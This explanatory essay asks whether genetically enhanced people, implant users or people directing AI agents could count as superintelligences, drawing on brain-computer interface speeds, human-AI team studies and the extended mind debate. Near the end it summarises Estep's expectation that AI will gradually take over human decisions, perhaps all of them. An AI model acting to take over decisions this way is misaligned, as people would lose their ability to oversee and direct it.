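IQ is a ranking, and nobody could rank as high as 550 or 1,600 among the people who have ever lived, so these scores can't describe how well someone would think. In Hsu's calculation, they count favourable genetic variants, expressed in units that describe ordinary people. They don't show whether such a person could beat any particular machine.

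The calculation does support the more modest conclusion that a person with several hundred fewer unfavourable variants than von Neumann could well be cleverer than anyone so far, even if each improvement helped less than the one before. Random reproduction has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of human genes, so it would be surprising if von Neumann had the best one.

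## How much does joining a person to a computer add?

Genetic enhancement would take decades, but surgeons can already connect an adult's brain to a computer. So far these connections have helped paralysed people speak or type again, though more slowly than usual. They have not made anyone cleverer, and there are good reasons to doubt that a faster connection would. People can also work with computers through an ordinary screen, as Vinge proposed. Teams of people and computers once beat the best machines at chess, but a person adds less as the machine improves.

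### How fast people communicate through implants

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into words or cursor movements. For speech, surgeons place electrodes in the area that controls the mouth and throat muscles. The patient tries to speak, and software works out the most likely sounds and then the most likely words.

The best evidence comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). The patient was a 45-year-old man who was paralysed and could barely speak clearly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement. Over nearly two years, he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced almost 2 million words, at an average of 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 92 percent of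 his sentences as at least mostly correct, counting those he had fixed himself.

He could go faster only by accepting more errors. When he voiced sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right at about 31 words per minute. When he only mouthed them, he reached about 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 percent.

In October 2026, Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced that a patient with ALS had reached a higher speed of 75 words per minute, with errors in 5.8 percent of words. But 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that this result comes from the patient's first week with the implant. Neuralink has not published a full paper, and it is unclear whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the patient was speaking freely. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported a faster speed, 78 words per minute,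 in 2023.

Other implants let people type by imagining finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6 percent of words. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the fastest user began at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110 with practice, although the design of the decoding software stayed the same. Neuralink's users have typed at up to 40 words per minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

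| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for an audience | 160 | – |
| Typing by an advanced typist | 120 | – |
| UCSF speech implant (2023) | 78 | – |
| Neuralink speech implant, first week (2026) | 75 | 5.8% |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, everyday use (2026) | 56 | – |
| Neuralink, imagined typing (2026) | 40 | – |
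| Brown University, attempted typing (2026) | 22 | 1.6% |

For someone who can speak or type normally, every implant in the table would be a step down. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes a post by Musk promising that within a few years output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing". Neuralink's stated target for its speech trial is lower, at 140 words per minute.

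Implants come closer to normal performance at moving a cursor. Researchers measure this in bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Neuralink says that people typically use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and that one of its patients exceeded 10 within a week. Card and colleagues' patient reached 2.9, using electrodes in his brain's speech area. These scores depend on the test, however. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people scored only about 5 or 6 bits per second with a mouse, and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery.

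### Why thought might run at 10 bits per second

Musk founded Neuralink because he thinks people have "a bandwidth problem". He believes the brain could exchange far more information with a computer if the information did not have to pass through slow fingers. The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call this "the Musk illusion". They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, and that the brain sets this limit.

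Their method is to count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A typist who hits a key slightly harder, for instance, has not conveyed anything extra. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or 2 per second. At 5 characters per word, that is 10 characters per second. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. So:

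2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A person speaking at 160 words per minute conveys only about 13 bits per second by the same calculation. That is not much more than the fingers convey, which suggests that the fingers are not what limits the rate.

Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. The order of a pack of cards contains about 226 bits, and a champion memorised it in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. A champion at memorising strings of zeros and ones reached only about 5 bits per second.

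The senses handle information much faster than people act on it. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times the rate of behaviour. Even a single neuron in the brain's cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which matches the rate of a whole person's behaviour.

By the same arithmetic, at 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character, an implant that produces 56 words per minute transmits 4.7 bits per second, and Neuralink's, at 75 words per minute, transmits 6.3. Vinge hoped for a link of 100 bits per second, but he counted 5 bits per character. At 1 bit per character, his link would carry about 20 bits of English per second. If Zheng and Meister are right, few people could think of things to say fast enough to fill it, and they suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead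 of an implant.

### Is the estimate right?

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for simple choices in a laboratory to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites a study that found a rate of about 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word is, given the conversation so far, and found that conversational English carries about 13 bits per second. Much of the difference between 39 and 13 comes from context, because a word that a listener half expects conveys less than the same word heard alone. All of these rates are tiny compared with what the senses take in.

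A more serious objection is that the estimate covers only deliberate behaviour. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski argue that most of the information a person handles goes into controlling movement. They may be right, but this does little to support implants as a route to superintelligence. Someone who wants to prove theorems or plan a business needs more deliberate thought, which Sauerbrei accepts is slow.

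People may also absorb a great deal without noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Allowing for the kittens' head movements, the stripes covered about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible angles. Learning that range perfectly takes only about 2 bits (log₂ of 180 ÷ 40), even though the kittens had looked at the stripes for a long time. So a visible change in the brain can involve very little information, but one example cannot rule out other kinds of unconscious learning.

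Finally, all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) accepts that a faster stream of plans or ideas might exist inside the brain and leaves its size to be settled by experiments, but expects gains from better implants to tail off. A skilled cuber makes only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn next, and leaves the details to trained fingers. An implant could carry out each decision sooner, but the cuber would still need time to make the next one.

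Jiang also points out that not all brain activity is meant to be communicated. While choosing a word, a person may briefly activate several others and reject them. An implant that transmitted them all would be faster, but it would send words the person did not mean to say. To prevent this, the user has to confirm what is sent, which takes deliberate attention.

Someone who communicates slowly can still think brilliantly. A typical chess position has about 32 legal moves, so naming one takes only 5 bits, though finding the best one may take enormous calculation. The limit of 10 bits per second therefore restricts how much a person can exchange with a machine, but doesn't directly limit the quality of either's thinking. It does suggest that most of what a person and a computer could achieve together is already possible with a screen and a keyboard.

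### Bostrom's case against implants

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 book. According to *SRG 4*, he considered the hope that implants would give people perfect recall and fast arithmetic, but gave three main reasons why implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence.

The first is the risk to health. *AI as IA* lists scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among the dangers of implanted electrodes, and adds that someone might hijack the device. Experience since 2014 is encouraging but limited. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) says that the company had 21 participants by January 2026 and reported no serious harm from the device. But even if 1 in 10 patients came to serious harm, there would be an 11 percent chance of seeing no cases among 21 people (0.9^21). Some of the implant's threads also pulled back from the brain of Neuralink's first patient, and the company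 had to change its methods. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such uncertainty in order to communicate, but a healthy person has much less to gain and more to lose.

Bostrom also argued that implants would struggle to compete with the connections people already have. The optic nerve carries up to about 100 million bits per second, so a screen can show someone far more than they can use. Zheng and Meister describe implants that bypass the eye's own cells and stimulate the retina directly with signals from a camera. After decades of work, every patient was still legally blind, and the major companies had gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A computer that describes the scene aloud can be more useful and needs no surgery.

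Bostrom's remaining reason was that the brain would probably be a bottleneck anyway. If an implant delivered ten arguments at once, someone who can follow only one at a time would still have to take them in turn. Zheng and Meister's estimate, published ten years later, is the best numerical support for this claim so far. Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Computers can exchange files because they share file formats, but brains have no shared format for a concept such as justice.

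### What the companies reply

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who heads the rival implant maker Paradromics, largely accepts the low estimates. He says that even an interface with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything they wanted to do over a 1959 telephone modem, at 100 bits per second. He also calculates that describing the posture of 14 major groups of joints ten times a second, with only ten positions for each group, takes about 465 bits per second. This counts against Musk's view, because it means the body could already convey much more than the mind supplies.

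Angle still wants implants that handle a lot of data, partly because an implant may have to record a great deal of noisy brain activity to identify one intended word, just as a speed camera needs a detailed picture to read the few characters on a number plate. This explains why Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device. That figure measures how much the hardware can pick up, not how fast a patient can communicate.

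His other reason is that people care about more than completing tasks. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The decision contains only one bit of information, but the fun is in spotting the animal and making the throw. A paralysed player could win by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would have none of that fun. Angle therefore hopes to restore the experience of seeing and moving, and later to offer other applications, some of them non-medical.

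These are good reasons to build implants, but they don't answer Bostrom's argument. A device that made golf feel real again would be wonderful for its user without making them any better at science. Musk's aim is more relevant, since he wants people to merge with AI so that it doesn't leave them behind. But *AI as IA* observes that it is much less clear how the merger would work.

The most promising response would be to remove the bottleneck itself. Markus Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between the brain's speed and its capacity would be smaller. An implant that made this possible might produce a new kind of mind. A chess grandmaster, for example, considers moves one at a time and would gain a huge advantage from considering them all at once. But nobody knows why people can pursue only one line of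 thought at a time, so engineers don't know what to change. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, doubts that neural engineering can get past the limit.

### What happened to mixed chess teams

Chess offers the longest record of what people add to machines without surgery. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

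In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Teams of grandmasters with strong computers entered, but two American amateurs using three computers at once won. They were good at choosing which positions to examine more deeply and at comparing the programs' suggestions. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

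That skill was valuable because the programs of the time had weaknesses a person could learn to spot, such as misjudging positions where nothing happens for many moves. Those weaknesses became rarer as programs improved. No single match marks the point at which people stopped helping, but correspondence chess suggests they now add little. Its players have days for each move and may use computers, yet nearly all top-level games end in draws. If human judgement still made much difference, the players with the best judgement should win more often.

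### Do people still improve on the best systems?

Outside chess, the standard summary is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

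When people in these experiments were better than the AI, combining the two tended to improve on both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Teams also tended to do worse than the better partner alone on decisions, such as whether a review was fake, and did relatively better at creating things like text. The AI systems tested are now very old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. But the pattern is more worrying now, because AI is the stronger partner in many more fields.

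In medicine, a person and a language model together can do worse than the model alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than a group without them. Users often left out important details or failed to adopt a correct suggestion. The models were already dated by 2026, and better ones might ask better questions, but the experiment shows that a capable model doesn't help if it and the user fail to exchange the necessary information.

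Doctors can still improve on a model's accuracy when their knowledge reaches the final diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models, for 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes. A formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule a model. This is good evidence that doctors' knowledge could add to that of the models of that time, though a single doctor chatting with a model might not achieve the same gain.

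In mathematics, people have recently helped more with understanding results than with finding them, as when researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even that role is hard to keep up. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. If there were 300, each 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words per minute would need 200 hours to read them once and much longer to check them. Genewein and colleagues expect that people could become bottlenecks in tasks that still require them, which would increase the pressure to automate their work too.

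In fast-moving tasks, waiting for a person is itself a disadvantage. Zheng and Meister note that organisers of StarCraft video game tournaments limit AI players to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. A team that needed its human member to approve every action would have the same handicap.

### When overruling the machine helps

A person can catch many of a machine's mistakes and still make the results worse by overruling its correct answers. Suppose a machine diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. A doctor reviews every answer, catching 40 percent of the errors but wrongly overruling 10 percent of the correct answers. The table shows the result for this machine and for a better one that gets 990 right, with the doctor's rates unchanged.

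| | Machine is 90% accurate | Machine is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the machine alone | 900 | 990 |
| Errors she puts right | +40 | +4 |
| Correct answers she spoils | −90 | −99 |
| Correct answers from the team | 850 | 895 |

With the first machine, the team is right 85 percent of the time. If the doctor alone would be right 75 percent of the time, she will see that the machine has helped her, but may not notice that she has made its results worse. The better machine makes the team more accurate, but the team is now 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the machine alone, instead of 5. To do no harm, she could spoil at most 40 of the first machine's 900 correct answers (4.4 percent) and 4 of the second machine's 990 (0.4 percent).

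She could do better by overruling the first machine less often. Suppose 20 of the patients mentioned a symptom to her that isn't in their files. The machine gets only 8 of these cases right, while she would get 18. If she overrules it only in those cases, the team gets 910 right, which is more than either would alone. This works because she has information the machine lacks and can check the file to confirm that it was missing. If she only had a feeling that some answers looked wrong, she would be back in the situation in the table. The machine could help by reporting which facts it used and which answers had low confidence, so that the team could tell which answer to trust.

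The early freestyle chess teams met this condition, because good players knew where programs went wrong. Most later teams don't, because a grandmaster who disagrees with a program that would beat him in almost every game has little reason to think he is right this time.

The same condition limits how far a team could go towards superintelligence. In the comments on *SRG 4*, one reader argued that a person with an AI is not below human level in any domain, because the person can cover for the machine's weaknesses. This helps while AI remains uneven, since a superintelligence must do well in virtually all domains. But where the machine is weak, the team is only about as good as the person, and the definition requires it to be far better than the smartest possible humans. The team could meet that standard only if the machine improved in those domains too. The person would then have less and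 less to add, until the team reached what Genewein and colleagues call human obsolescence. Another reader similarly commented that most of the superintelligence would come from the AI.

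## Do enhanced humans count as superintelligences?

No drug, embryo test or implant available today would bring anyone close to superintelligence. Whether a future enhancement could do so depends on how well it works and on what "possible" means in "the smartest possible humans".

### Three meanings of "possible"

Under the narrowest meaning, the baseline is the smartest person that unaided birth and upbringing could produce. This needs some limit on luck, because ordinary reproduction could in theory give one child every favourable gene variant. A sensible limit is the cleverest person one would expect among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. On a bell curve, that person is about 6.7 standard deviations above average. The exact number of people makes little difference, since the cleverest of a trillion would be at about 7.0. A sufficiently enhanced human could exceed this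 baseline.

A genetic baseline sets the standard at the smartest person any human genome could produce. If Hsu is even roughly right about how many variants affect intelligence, that standard is far above the natural baseline. Embryo selection could at best equal it, because the baseline already includes every genome that selection could produce, but an implant might take someone past it.

The broadest meaning sets the baseline at the smartest person that any enhancement could produce. If a new implant made a woman a better thinker than anyone before her, she would still be human, so the smartest possible human must be at least as smart as she is. The same reasoning applies to anyone who gets a better implant later, so no enhanced human can exceed this baseline.

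The enhanced baseline might exclude machines too. If a close link to a computer is an enhancement, the smartest possible human could be someone linked to the best possible AI. An AI on its own might never do better, and a definition that nothing can meet is useless. Genewein and colleagues fixed their human experts' technology at its 2010 level to avoid a similar problem. The natural baseline is the best choice because it also stays roughly fixed while enhancements improve.

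### Six cases

The table applies four definitions to six people. "Size" means the person isn't capable enough, and "wording" means the definition covers only machines.

| Case | Common definition, natural baseline | Bostrom (1998) | Good (1965) | Genewein and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A natural genius | No: size | No: size | No: wording and size | No: wording and size |
| A person on modafinil | No: size | No: size | No: wording and size | No: wording and size |
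| The best of ten embryos | No: size | No: size | No: wording and size | No: wording and size |
| A product of iterated selection | Perhaps | Perhaps, if broad enough | No: wording | No: wording and size |
| A user of a present-day implant | No: size | No: size | No: wording and size | No: wording and size |
| A person directing many AI agents | Depends on whether they form one agent | Depends on whether they form one agent | Only the agents could | Only the agents could |

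A natural genius does not count as a superintelligence, because people like her set the baseline. The drug modafinil has small and uncertain benefits. Choosing the best of ten embryos would probably add two to seven IQ points. Seven points is less than half a standard deviation, so even the cleverest natural person would not be far beyond the baseline if she gained that much.

Iterated selection is the only biological method here that might produce a large enough gain, if scientists learn to do it and extra favourable variants keep helping. Good's definition would still exclude the result, but only because it is limited to machines. A reader commenting on *SRG 4* rewrote it for an "ultraintelligent person", who could produce even better people and so start an intelligence explosion. Another reader doubted that far surpassing everyone else would be enough to let a person design better people,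 since a wasp might far surpass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer.

Breadth is another obstacle. One commenter objected that someone three standard deviations above von Neumann still wouldn't have the time or memory to be an expert in every field. Suppose there are 200 fields, an ordinary expert takes ten years to master one, and an enhanced human learns 20 times as fast. She would need 100 years to match the experts in all of them. That is a serious problem under Bostrom's 1998 definition, which requires her to greatly outperform the best human brains in practically every field. It matters less if she only has to beat the smartest possible human, because that person can't master 200 fields either.

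DeepMind's definition excludes her twice, because she isn't artificial and could hardly outdo tens of thousands of experts by herself.

Present-day implants communicate more slowly than ordinary speech, so their users don't outperform other humans by enough to count as superintelligences. An implant that let someone follow many lines of thought at once might produce what Vinge called strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. Bostrom's definition would include such a person.

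The person directing AI agents is the hardest case, because it isn't clear who or what the candidate is.

### Is a person with an AI one mind?

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant turns the shapes. Most people would call what the implant does thinking. The button does the same job, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

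Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas his counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he checked. They count the notebook as part of his memory because he consults it constantly, can do so easily and automatically trusts what he finds. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure this is necessary.

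An AI model on a phone is about as easy to consult as a notebook, but the condition about trust is a problem. A person who automatically believes all the model's answers will share its mistakes. If she checks them, she will often do better, but then the model is no longer part of her mind in the way that Otto's notebook is part of his. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended", and prefers the term "AI extenders", which doesn't imply automatic trust.

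Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the whole approach. They joke that by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. They argue that an object doesn't become part of something just by being closely connected to it. Nerves make muscles contract, for example, but aren't part of them. They want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and suggest that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test because their meaning comes only from agreement among English speakers.

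They also argue that tools process information differently from brains, which is why phones, computers and DVD players can't use language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive. AI systems now do all three, so this evidence is out of date. But it is still no easier to count an AI as part of its user, because the more thinking an AI does by itself, the more it resembles a second mind. Someone who phoned Einstein with every physics question would get excellent answers without becoming a great physicist.

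Clark and Chalmers might partly disagree, since they think some of a person's beliefs could be held in the mind of a very close partner. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher propose the stricter condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. A mathematician who works through a proof with an AI, defends each step and corrects the errors might meet this condition, but someone who forwards the proof unread would not.

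The same question arises for machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until its developers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The system with those steps had an ability that the model alone lacked. If we credit an AI agent with what it can do using notes, search tools and checking programs, it seems unfair not to credit a person with what she can do using hers.

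But if tools count, they must count for the baseline as well. The smartest possible human would also have a notebook, a computer and perhaps the same AI, and then the woman with the AI would have no lead. She can be far ahead only of people with worse tools. So even if Clark and Chalmers are right, a person with an AI can't qualify until someone decides which tools the baseline humans may use.

### Removing the human

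Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of such a system lowers its performance, just as removing part of the brain would. When a person works with an AI, one can find out where the ability comes from by measuring how well they do together, and then how well each does without the other.

Suppose an engineer and her 1,000 AI agents solve 90 out of 100 difficult design problems, and she solves 5 alone. If the agents solve 90 without her, she adds nothing, and any superintelligence belongs to the agents. If they solve only 60 without her, the team has an ability that neither has alone, so the team is the candidate for superintelligence. Either way, she isn't a superintelligence, because without the agents she is an ordinary engineer. DeepMind's "human obsolescence" definition uses the same comparison, with a large group of people in place of the engineer.

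*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it "augmentation" when a human-AI team does better than the person alone, and "synergy" when it does better than either partner alone. Only synergy shows that both contribute. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, again found augmentation but no synergy on average. Teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better partner alone. The second figure doesn't quite measure the effect of removing the human, because the better partner was sometimes the person.

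The removal test can mislead in several ways. An average score may hide a rare but vital contribution. If the engineer prevents a disaster once in every 10,000 decisions, a trial of 100 decisions has a 99 percent chance of missing it. The score might also fall without her for reasons unrelated to thinking, for example because the agents need a human to sign contracts. Replacing her with someone else is a useful further check, because if any adult would do, the ability isn't hers. Removing the AI can also mislead, because people who have relied on it for years may have lost skills.

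The test also doesn't account for whose goals the team is pursuing. If a man gets out of his self-driving car, it can drive as well as before, but it no longer has the goal he gave it of getting to his daughter's school. Estep (2026) describes current language models similarly in *Instrumental succession*, arguing that they have no lasting final goal of their own and that users' goals pass through them.

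If a superintelligent AI worked like this, its user would not count as a superintelligence, even though she would be the one achieving her goals. The definition measures skill at choosing means, and that skill would be the AI's. Similarly, a dull king with brilliant ministers may get everything he wants without being brilliant himself.

Estep doubts that people will keep even the role of choosing goals. Companies protect their AI systems from attack, improve them and buy them more computing power for their own purposes, but he expects that AI will gradually take over more decisions as a result, perhaps all of them. The removal test could give the same score throughout this change. An engineer who once decided what to build might end up approving whatever the agents proposed, and the number of problems they solved need not change.

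### Could a society qualify when no member does?

Groups often outperform individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved simple reasoning problems much more often than people working alone, seemingly in part because members rejected one another's bad suggestions. But in a 1952 experiment with problems like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study found that how well groups did across various tasks had more to do with how well members coordinated than with how intelligent they were. A society might therefore gain less from enhancing its members than their individual scores would suggest.

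Size helps most when people can divide the work. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a team that anyone on the internet could join. Similarly, *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* says that in the video game StarCraft, a team of fairly good players sharing one army will lose to a single excellent player.

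Some scientific discoveries may be out of reach for a group of average people, however large. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed. A group also can't speed up a single chain of reasoning, because each step can't start until the one before it is finished.

A society of a million people as clever as von Neumann would transform science, and might beat DeepMind's tens of thousands of experts on many research problems. But at Go, or any other task that depends on one person's insight, it would do about as well as its best member. If no member was far beyond the smartest possible human, the society wouldn't be either at those tasks. It would therefore fail a definition that requires this superiority in virtually all domains, unless such tasks are rare.

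Arbital adds that companies often choose strategies that outsiders can see are mistaken, partly because executives have interests of their own. Enhanced people might make cleverer plans, but they could still disagree about what they wanted. They would find it very hard to meet Yudkowsky's standard that nobody should expect to find a better plan than the one a superintelligence chose.

A large enhanced society would probably contain some people who individually exceeded the natural baseline. Suppose the IQs of a million people followed a bell curve with the usual spread and an average of 130. About one of them would be as clever as the cleverest of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. With an average of 160, about 3,500 would be. So a society clever enough to be a serious candidate for superintelligence would soon have members who were candidates themselves, unless the enhancement made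 everyone very similar.

### Should the word cover people?

The case for counting enhanced humans is that the definition concerns what an agent can do. A woman who could plan far better than anyone else might win elections, wars and fortunes, and she would be as hard to outwit as a machine with the same ability. Restricting the word to machines also leads to odd results. If surgeons replaced her brain cells one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, at some point she would become a machine and meet Good's definition, even though her abilities hadn't changed.

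One argument for reserving the word "superintelligence" for machines is that digital minds have advantages biological ones lack. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying, running faster on better computers, and sharing what each copy learns. If an AI and an enhanced woman were equally brilliant on Monday, the AI's owners might be running 10,000 copies of it by Friday, while there would still be only one of her, and she would need sleep. Using one word for both could lead people to fear her too much or the AI too little. This is a good reason to distinguish digital minds from biological ones, but an uploaded human mind would have the same advantages as the AI.

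A stronger reason is that people have rights. If an AI seems dangerous, its developers can switch it off, search its memory or retrain it. Doing the same to a person would mean killing her, invading her privacy or brainwashing her. If a ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill covered enhanced humans, parents and doctors could go to prison for creating a child, and a court would have to decide what to do with the child.
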